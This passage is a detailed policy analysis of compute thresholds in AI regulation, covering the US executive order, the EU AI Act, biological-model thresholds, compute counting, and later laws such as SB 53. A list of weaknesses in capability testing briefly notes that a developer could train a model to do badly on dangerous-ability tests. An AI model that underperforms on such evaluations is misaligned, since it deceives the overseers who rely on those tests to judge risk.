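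Hooker and her opponents cite the same estimate, that these later improvements help a model roughly as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could perform like an unimproved model trained with 10^26. Heim and Koessler replied that the largest models get these improvements too, and that some methods work better on larger models, so a small model is unlikely to jump several generations ahead. They suggested that regulators could allow for future improvements by setting the compute threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would.

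*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a Transformer article from about October 2024, made a narrower claim. It acknowledged that small models sometimes beat larger ones but argued that the best language models at any given time had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Hooker's comparisons don't contradict this, because many of them are between a newer small model and an older large one. The narrower claim is the relevant one for a rule about new frontier models.

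### From general ability to dangerous ability

The evidence is thinner for the claim that more capable models are more likely to have dangerous abilities. In November 2023, less than three weeks after Biden signed the order, Bommasani of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM 2023) wrote that nobody had shown that compute reliably predicts how a model will do on tests for risk. He also considered the tests too immature to base a law on, so researchers had little to compare compute with.

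Some undesirable traits increase with model size. Hooker cited studies in which larger models produced more toxic text and memorized more rare details from their training data, which can expose private information. But these effects appeared in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. The studies support a link between scale and risk, but they give no reason to set a threshold at 10^26.

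The main dispute is about abilities that seem to appear suddenly, which researchers call emergent. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, and scores jumped in versions trained with more than about 2 × 10^22 operations. If dangerous abilities also emerge this way, a developer could train a slightly larger model and get a much more dangerous one.

Some researchers think the jumps come from the way tests score answers. Imagine a test that asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. The digits are independent in this invented example, so the chance of passing is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power:

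| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model improves steadily, but its test score stays near zero and then shoots up. Pistillo and his co-authors at the Institute for Law & AI replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones people care about. Instructions for making a poison either work or don't, and a smooth score would give no warning if nobody had thought to measure it.

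Hooker, by contrast, concluded that no one had given a scientific justification for 10^26 or for the European Union's line of 10^25. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token, she wrote, but results on actual tasks are much less regular. The ability to write code has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Researchers often fit their curves to fewer than 100 models, and small errors grow when anyone extends a curve far beyond the data, as a government must do to choose a threshold.

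She was right about the number. The unpredictability she described does not establish which scale is dangerous, but it is a reason to test models larger than any before them, since nobody can rule out a new ability in advance.

Some defenders of thresholds thought it was unreasonable to demand a scientifically exact number. The institute, also known as LawAI, argued this in comments on a draft report about frontier AI in California, noting that governments in every other field set cutoffs for traits that vary continuously. Hooker had already discussed two such cutoffs, speed limits and blood alcohol limits for drivers, and thought they worked because the quantities behind them are stable and well understood. Regulators setting a speed limit can also learn from a long record of crashes, but no comparable record existed for AI models trained with 10^26 operations.

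Compute also does not reflect what a developer did to make a model safer. Hooker gave the example of two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which had safety training. A compute threshold treats them the same. This may be reasonable for an early check, because users of a published model can cheaply remove its safety training. The objection is much stronger when compute is used to decide whether a model may be sold.

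Greater capability can even reduce some risks. Heim and Koessler noted that more capable models may make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick, but that people also rely on them for more important work. They wrote that there wasn't enough data to tell which effect was larger.

### From dangerous ability to harm

On 31 October 2023, the day after the signing, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani wrote in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that a compute threshold, or any other test fixed in advance, was unlikely to identify which individual models were risky. They thought the reports might still help the government understand risks across the industry. Like Morrison Foerster, they expected some developers to stay just under the threshold.

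Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed their argument in March 2024 in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, which described policymakers as having settled on 10^26 "rather arbitrarily". They argued that the danger of most misuse depends on the setting in which someone uses a model. Three of their cases show how:

- A phishing email is a normal-looking email with a harmful link or attachment. The model writes the email without seeing where the link leads, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails.
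- Information about dangerous microbes is already on the internet. The hard parts of making a biological weapon include getting materials, growing the microbes safely and spreading them.
- Misleading people doesn't require false statements. A propagandist can have a model summarize accurate news stories and then add a misleading context.

According to this argument, the best defenses are usually outside the model. Email filters catch phishing messages whoever wrote them, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers. The essay made an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

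*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted many of these points but argued that some safety measures do belong in the model. Heim and Koessler also listed reasons that two equally capable models could cause different amounts of harm, including how many malicious people want to use AI and can, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well a society copes with emergencies.

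The argument that harm depends on use undermines the case for compute as a measure of expected harm more than it undermines the case for collecting early information. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wanted red-team testing to give early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do, so that defenders could prepare. The order's reports could have helped with this, but only to the extent that companies looked hard for dangerous abilities. The order relied on the companies' own tests, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor thought outsiders should do the testing, because a developer that discovered a misuse it couldn't prevent would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

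Also in November 2023, Bommasani proposed basing the strictest rules on a model's actual effect on society. He wrote that compute measures the resources a developer uses before release and can't reflect how widely the developer distributes the model afterward. His example was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that took far less compute than leading language models but contributed directly to the spread of AI-generated pornography. A single compute threshold low enough to include it would also include many language models.

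On 1 December 2023, Stanford CRFM turned this into a proposal for the European Union's AI Act. Every foundation model developer would publish basic information, including the compute used. Stricter duties, such as outside audits, would apply once a model had shown significant impact. Regulators could estimate impact from the number of paying customers, applications built on the model, or people using those applications.

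Impact is closer to what governments care about, but it can only be measured after release. Bommasani acknowledged that this would make it harder for a regulator to influence how a developer builds a model. Relying on impact would also not address the theft of a model before release or a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally. In 2023, nobody had a system for tracking which applications used which models.

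### Harms below the line and the effect on competition

Critics also complained that thresholds drew attention away from harm that AI was already causing. Bommasani's November article opened with the examples of sexual images made without consent and disinformation before elections. Hooker asked governments to say which future dangers justified a threshold that covered no model then in use, because governments had few technical staff and would have to take them from other work. Cohere's policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* raised a similar concern about neglecting near-term risks, though the company had an interest in the outcome.

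Heim and Koessler argued that most AI rules should not depend on compute. They would deal with discrimination in hiring or education through rules for those uses, and with copyright and privacy through rules for every general-purpose model. Ordinary criminal and liability law would still apply. Their argument holds as long as those other rules exist. The reporting requirement probably took few staff away from other AI rules, since the Bureau of Industry and Security expected no more than 15 companies to report.

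Critics also disagreed about whom the threshold would help. Senator Cruz complained in 2024 that the order would protect established companies. Lebron (2023) had predicted the opposite in *Agustin Lebron on the new AI Executive Order (from my email)*, a message published in October on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He thought the threshold would encourage challengers to OpenAI, because they could build up to it while OpenAI faced extra duties. He also expected more research into training models on less data.

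Transformer argued that the alternatives to compute thresholds would be worse for small companies. If a government tested directly for dangerous abilities instead, every new model would need testing, which only large companies could easily afford. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in rented computing, at a price they called optimistic. More cautious assumptions give $520 million, but even $70 million is far more than most start-ups can spend.

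This defense works only while large runs remain expensive and the duties stay light.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's main answer to the critics was that compute should be used only to select models for a closer look. Tests of the models themselves should then determine which safety measures developers must take. They argued that duties based on a cruder measure should be less burdensome and easier to reverse.

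Other laws also use rough filters. The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a measure of size rather than harm. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but lets the developer argue otherwise.

A filter can be useful even when most of the models it selects are harmless. Suppose that developers release 1,000 models in a year, that 6 of them are dangerous, and that a thorough test always identifies a dangerous model. The numbers here are invented. A false alarm is a harmless model that the filter selects for testing, and a miss is a dangerous model that it doesn't select.

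| Rule | Models tested | Dangerous models found | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High compute line | 20 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Lower compute line | 100 | 5 | 95 | 1 |
| Test every model | 1,000 | 6 | 994 | 0 |
| High line, with most danger in small models | 20 | 2 | 18 | 4 |

With the high compute threshold, four out of five tested models are not dangerous. Even so, a model above the threshold is about 100 times as likely to be dangerous as one below it (20 percent versus 0.2 percent), so testers find most of the dangerous models with 2 percent of the tests needed to check every model. Lowering the threshold finds one more dangerous model but requires 80 more tests.

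The last row is closer to what Hooker feared. A model above the threshold is still about 25 times as likely to be dangerous as one below it, but four of the six dangerous models fall below it. A threshold can therefore be an efficient way to choose models for testing and still miss most of the dangerous ones. Officials would be making a serious mistake if they treated an unselected model as safe.

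Nobody knew the real numbers in 2023. Sixteen false alarms are a small burden if each one requires a few hundred hours of paperwork, but a large one if each causes a year's delay.

Timing is the other advantage of compute. A developer that knows the figure beforehand can strengthen its security before there is a valuable model to steal. A test of abilities comes too late for that. Pistillo and his co-authors listed other weaknesses of capability tests:

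- Different testers use different methods and may reach different conclusions.
- Tests can show that a model has an ability, but it is much harder to prove that it lacks one.
- Outsiders need access to the model to check the results.
- A developer could train a model to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities.

They accepted that ability is closer to risk than compute is, and wanted regulators to use both.

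Heim and Koessler thought the order's reporting duty fit this role. They expected companies to run safety tests voluntarily, to avoid looking irresponsible to the government. That is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect.

Treating compute as a filter also became the more widely accepted view. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. They did not agree on how to justify particular compute thresholds, and some warned that developers could get around them.

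### The line for biological models

The order's lower threshold, 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, is a good test of the filter idea because it addressed a specific danger. Officials were worried about pandemics, and biological models use much less compute than general ones.

By July 2024, the model xTrimoPGLM had been trained with about six times as much compute as this threshold, and several other models were within a factor of ten of it. Hooker wrote that these models did not seem clearly more dangerous than earlier ones, so the threshold may have been too low.

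Heim and Koessler, who defended the general threshold, were unsure about the one for biological models. They distinguished specialized tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, from larger models such as ESM3. Data quality matters a great deal for the specialized tools. The larger models learn from sequences much as a language model learns from text, so scaling laws might apply to them. There was little published research on scaling for either kind.

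The biological threshold was also much cheaper to reach than the general one. Under the assumptions that give $520 million for a run of 10^26 operations, a run of 10^23, a thousandth the size, would cost about $520,000. A well-funded university laboratory can afford that, so cost did not protect small developers from the biological threshold as it did from the general one.

The word "primarily" in the order also left a gap. Hooker pointed out that a developer could keep biological data below half of the total and face only the 10^26 threshold. Galactica, a model trained on scientific text, could already work with biological sequences although they made up less than half of its training data. Pistillo and his co-authors added that a regulator would find it hard to check what share of the data was biological.

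The biological threshold would also not have covered MegaSyn, the clearest warning in the debate. Researchers turned this drug-discovery program toward finding poisons, and it produced tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours. The threshold would not have applied at any level of compute, because MegaSyn designed small molecules and did not learn from DNA or protein sequences.

A newer model shows how much the choice of data can matter. In February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order, the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organization in California, released Evo 2, which learns from DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The usual rule gives

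6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations,

about 22 times the biological threshold. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. A model with a tenth of the compute that had trained on those genomes might have been a greater concern.

The biological threshold was therefore a weaker filter than the general one. Its supporters could reasonably argue that a report is a small burden when the possible harm is a pandemic. But a rule based on the training data and on whether a model could help design a dangerous virus would have targeted the danger that worried officials much more closely.

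### Did dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models?

Transformer's article predicted that new dangerous abilities would probably appear first in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute, because leading companies were putting their money into scale. It also discussed OpenAI's newly introduced o1 as a reason for doubt. The model gets better results by working through a problem at length before answering, which uses more compute at inference.

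OpenAI's releases in 2025 did not fit the prediction that more training compute means more risk. In February it released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model, and rated the model's biological and chemical risk as medium. In August it released GPT-5 and treated the version that reasons at length as high risk in the same area. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more effort into training after the main run.

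This is weaker evidence against thresholds than it may seem. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the higher rating as a precaution, without firm proof that the model could help a novice make a weapon. Two models from one company are too few to settle the question, and developers rarely publish the compute figures that a wider comparison would need. Both models came from one of the few companies that thresholds were meant to cover, so even a rough filter would have led officials to the right developer.

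The comparison is a bigger problem for ranking models by danger within that small group. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main training run, arguing that later training used little compute and lacked established scaling laws. By that count, GPT-4.5 would have ranked as the more dangerous of the two.

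## Can a fixed threshold keep up with changes in AI?

Whether a model crosses 10^26 operations depends on which operations the developer has to count, and the 2023 order left much of that open. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, later recommended counting rules in *Measuring Training Compute*. The European Commission (2025) also later issued official rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explain how companies should apply the EU's AI Act.

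| What a developer might count | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on shorter numbers | same as any other | same as any other |
| Values recomputed to save memory | no | no |
| Discarded versions and failed experiments | no | no |
| Writing synthetic training data | not addressed | yes, unless the data are public |
| Training a "teacher" model | not addressed | no |
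| Training a reward model | not addressed | no |
| Permitted error | under 5% from approximations | 30% |

The Forum counts operations on long and short numbers equally because it thinks capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Fist and colleagues use "bit operations", which give longer numbers more weight. A run of 10^26 operations can therefore fall above or below their threshold, depending on whether the developer used 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

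Leaving out failed experiments makes sense when measuring one model, because an abandoned run adds nothing to the final parameters. But it excludes a great deal of computing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarizes press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or to serving users.

Synthetic data are text or other material that one model produces for another to learn from. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the computing used to generate all 100. It exempts public synthetic data because a developer may not be able to tell them apart from other public data.

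In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to copy the output of a larger "teacher". The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, which can be most of the total. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, an Epoch AI article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. The regulator may already know about the teacher if the same company trained it, but may see only the student's small training run if the teacher came from elsewhere.

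### One model, five totals

Take an invented model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its main run takes

6 × 400 billion × 30 trillion = 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

Suppose reinforcement learning afterwards takes a fifth as much compute, the share Epoch AI gives for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Suppose also that generating synthetic data takes a quarter as much, as it did for Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. Finally, suppose the developer abandoned one run a third of the way through and distilled from a teacher model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train.

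| What the total includes | Operations added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.4 × 10^25 | 8.6 × 10^25 |
| Private synthetic data | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| Abandoned run | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.28 × 10^26 |
| Teacher's training | 2 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 |

Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main run. According to Epoch AI, the Biden order counts the main run plus later training, which still leaves this model below 10^26 operations. The Commission's rules also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which takes the total past 10^26. The 30 percent margin matters too, since a developer that reports 8.6 × 10^25 could have used 1.1 × 10^26.

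These choices matter a lot to a company near the threshold, but less to the policy as a whole. The gap between the main run and the Commission's total is 45 percent. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a developer's compute grows 45 percent in about three months.

### How better algorithms age the threshold

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better network designs, training methods or ways to choose data reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated, from more than 200 results on two standard collections of text published between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. An earlier study of computer vision, which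 Epoch AI's researchers also worked on, found a halving time of nine months, with a wider range of 4 to 25.

A halving every eight months is a gain of 2.8 times a year, which Epoch AI usually rounds to 3. If the gain is *g* times a year, then after *t* years the compute needed to match a 2023 model that took 10^26 operations is

10^26 ÷ *g*^*t*.

For October 2026, three years after the order, this gives:

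| Gain per year | Gain over three years | Compute for the same capability | Rental cost at 2023 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow end of Ho's range) | 5.9 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | $88 million |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | $19 million |
| 5.3 times (fast end of Ho's range) | 147 times | 6.8 × 10^23 | $3.5 million |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | $2.4 million |

The costs start from $520 million for 10^26 operations, the more cautious of the earlier estimates. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, a developer could match the 2023 model with about one and a half times the compute of GPT-3. That rate is faster than any in Ho's range, so it works better as an upper limit than as a forecast, although Ho's range leaves out most gains from training after the main run.

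The estimates are of progress in predicting text, and nobody has measured the equivalent rate for dangerous abilities. Better algorithms also help whoever has the most compute, so the largest models can stay ahead while smaller ones reach the level the largest used to have. But even at the slowest estimated rate, 10^26 operations corresponded to much more capability in 2026 than in 2023.

As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 foundation models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028. Regulators would then be checking models well behind the best ones.

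A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to pick out the handful of models at the frontier has to rise with the largest training runs. At the rates above, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have fallen 27-fold in three years for the first purpose and, with fourfold yearly growth in the largest runs, risen 64-fold for the second. The two thresholds would then be about 1,700 times apart. Heim and Koessler gave reasons for moving the threshold in either direction, and would raise it if experience showed that the models above it were fairly safe or if it began to burden small developers.

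### Spending after the main training run

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, the main training run accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's total training compute, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, showed how much a developer could gain from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 at its strongest setting scored 77 percent. On the hardest problems in a mathematics test, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably built on GPT-4o with less than 10 percent extra training compute, though OpenAI has not confirmed either point.

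If the compute from each stage of training were simply added together, a model like this would look about 10 percent larger than the one it came from. Epoch AI expects that spending the extra compute on a longer main run would have changed the scores very little. An operation in one stage of training can therefore improve a model much more than an operation in another.

Developers then increased this kind of training about tenfold every three to five months, while the main runs grew four- to fivefold a year. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of the main run and grows tenfold every four months, while the main run grows fivefold a year. Reinforcement learning would match the main run after about ten months and be twice as large after a year, so a rule that counted only the main run would then miss two thirds of the total. Epoch AI did not expect growth at that speed to last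 much more than another year, because reinforcement learning would soon take up most of the compute budget.

Part of o1's improvement came from inference, since the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Running a model takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token. With 100 billion active parameters, a 500-token answer takes about 10^14 operations, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning take 10^16. The second answer takes a hundred times as much compute and may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same. No rule about training can limit how much compute a user later uses to run the model. Connecting a model to search engines, programming tools and other software also adds abilities without extra training.

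Training compute can rise because developers want models that cost less to run. They sometimes train small models for far longer than Hoffmann's formula recommends. One anonymous model in the Commission's annex has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Training it took more compute than training a 3.8-billion-parameter model in the same annex. A developer may use training compute inefficiently to save money on every later answer, so a high total doesn't always mean an unusually capable model.

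### DeepSeek and GPT-5

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

R1-Zero, a version DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, took about a fifth more compute, for a total of 4 × 10^24 operations. During that extra training, its score on a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent. The total is one twenty-fifth of the order's threshold and 40 percent of the EU's. An American company that had trained the same model on its own chips would not have had to report it under the order.

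DeepSeek's V3 did about as well as GPT-4o on the tests DeepSeek published, and its training used roughly a sixth of the compute usually estimated for the original GPT-4, a weaker model. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 each year, it would fall by a factor of about 7 over the 21 months between the releases of GPT-4 and V3. DeepSeek's result therefore looks unusual mainly because a Chinese company achieved it and published the parameters.

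DeepSeek's R1 is weaker evidence against thresholds as an early warning. OpenAI had shown o1 four months before R1 came out, so officials watching the largest American developers would have seen this type of model first. But the warning would have been short. Epoch AI found that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, in models small enough to run on a personal computer.

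GPT-5 is a harder case because its developer, OpenAI, had led the move to training with more compute. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5's main training run would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the trend. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the drop with a rough calculation. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on the main run and $2 million on later training. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of later training might give equal performance after a main run costing only $20 million, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a larger model, but that would have taken more experiments, data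 and time, and its competitors were close behind.

Epoch AI also estimated that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times its compute. Three times GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 is 6 × 10^25, so most of them would have fallen below 10^26. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its competitors. For much of 2025, then, compute was a poor way to find the best individual model, although the companies that built the best models also had the most compute.

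Epoch AI thought this would not last. Developers had saved compute by expanding a stage of training that had been very small, and once that stage was large, they would need more compute again. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, so a good estimate of its training compute would test that prediction.

### Revising the number or the count

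Defenders of compute thresholds expected the number to change. The Institute for Law & AI article called for a way to update every threshold, and the Biden order had required the Commerce Department to make such updates regularly. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the law.

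The EU's experience shows that an updating clause does not guarantee an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. The Commission's power to fine companies began that August.

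The Commission can change thresholds faster when they are not in the law itself. Its guidelines also use compute to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The draft set this threshold at 10^22 operations and the final version raised it to 10^23, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission based the final number on eight widely used models with very roughly a billion parameters, which had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train.

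The other common answer is to count compute used after the main training run as well, which the AI Act already does. Heim and Koessler opposed this in 2024 because later training usually added about 1 percent and at most about 14, and because developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. R1-Zero's 20 percent was already higher than the figure for any large model they knew of. The practical objection has held up better, and the EU has partly accepted it for companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these companies become responsible as providers only if they use more than a third of the original training compute.

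Adding up the stages still counts every operation equally. Heim and Koessler discussed "effective compute", which adjusts the total for better algorithms. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, 3.7 × 10^24 operations in 2026 would count as 10^26 operations at 2023 efficiency. Heim and Koessler thought effective compute would track risk better than a plain total but would be much harder to measure. For example, Ho's range implies an adjustment of anywhere from 6 to 147 times after three years, so a regulator and a company could cite the same paper and disagree by a factor of about 25.

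A government could also set the threshold relative to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. The number of models above the threshold would then stay fairly steady. But a company would not know its duties until it knew how much compute its competitors had used, and a dangerous model would stop being covered simply because someone trained a much larger one.

Groups that want much stricter rules accept most of these problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes international limits on training. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists better algorithms, gains made after the main training run, and unclear methods for counting compute as weaknesses of its own thresholds.

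### What could replace compute

| Trigger | When a regulator can know it | Cost of measuring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | before training | low | better methods do more with less |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | during or after training | high | results depend on who tests and how hard they try |
| Cost of training | before training, roughly | low | depends on prices and accounting |
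| Company revenue | once a year | low | misses a rich company with few sales |
| Number of users | after release | low to medium | misses models used only inside a company |
| Company spending on AI research | once a year | medium | misses small developers |

Capability tests come closest to what governments worry about, but they are the most expensive option and the easiest to get wrong.

A threshold based on training cost appeals to lawmakers who want to protect small companies, but it exempts larger training runs each year as chips get cheaper. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26, so the cost test would have exempted some models over the compute threshold. Developers that own their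 hardware can also choose how much of its price to assign to each run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

Revenue is harder to manipulate because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. But it provides little information about a particular model, and a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors may have almost no sales while it trains a frontier model. User numbers also lag, because nobody uses a model before its release. Heim and Koessler suggested combining user numbers with compute, so that widely used models would get attention even if they had been cheap to train.

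The most developed case for regulating companies instead of individual models is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). It proposes rules for the companies that do the most ambitious AI research, triggered by a measure such as annual spending on that research. This would avoid arguments over which computing operations belong to which model. It would also cover experiments, security and the use of unreleased models inside a company, which a rule about single training runs can easily miss.

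The weakness of a threshold based on company spending is that a company is a very broad target. A large one may do a lot of ordinary AI research, while a small one could fine-tune a published model for a dangerous purpose and spend far less than the threshold. But the companies that can afford the largest training runs are few and well known, and GPT-5 suggests that this group changes more slowly than the amount of compute behind the best model. That is a considerable advantage for a reporting rule, which depends on knowing whom to ask.

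### What later laws chose

Later rules in the United States and Europe kept compute in most cases but rarely relied on it alone.

| Rule | What brings a model or company under it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | more than 10^25 operations, as a presumption the developer can contest | testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | more than 10^26 operations | export controls on model weights |
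| California's SB 53 (2025) | more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | published safety plans, incident reports |
| US executive order (June 2026) | classified tests of hacking ability | voluntary early access for the government |

The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, so it could cover a model like R1. The Omnibus, a 2026 law that delayed many of the Act's other duties, left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Companies that break the rules for these models face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

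The Diffusion Framework, which Kumar and Manning give as the American example, was a Biden administration rule on exports of chips and models. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the earlier bill. The law uses the order's figure of 10^26 to identify the models it covers and, unlike the order, specifies that the total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other significant changes after the original run. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The law also requires a state agency to review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

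New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 10^26 operations and a training cost of more than $100 million. To address small models that learn from large ones, it also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the law closer to California's, which has a $500 million revenue threshold.

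The June 2026 order took a different approach after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model the company said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* explains that a classified set of cybersecurity tests will determine which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order lets developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

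Testing for hacking ability fits the danger better than counting operations does, because a model that is unusually good at hacking qualifies even if it took little compute to train. But if the tests and the threshold are secret, a developer can't know in advance whether its model will be covered. The tests also measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help design a virus but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify. Taking part is voluntary, and CSIS doubted that the order would change much, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release.
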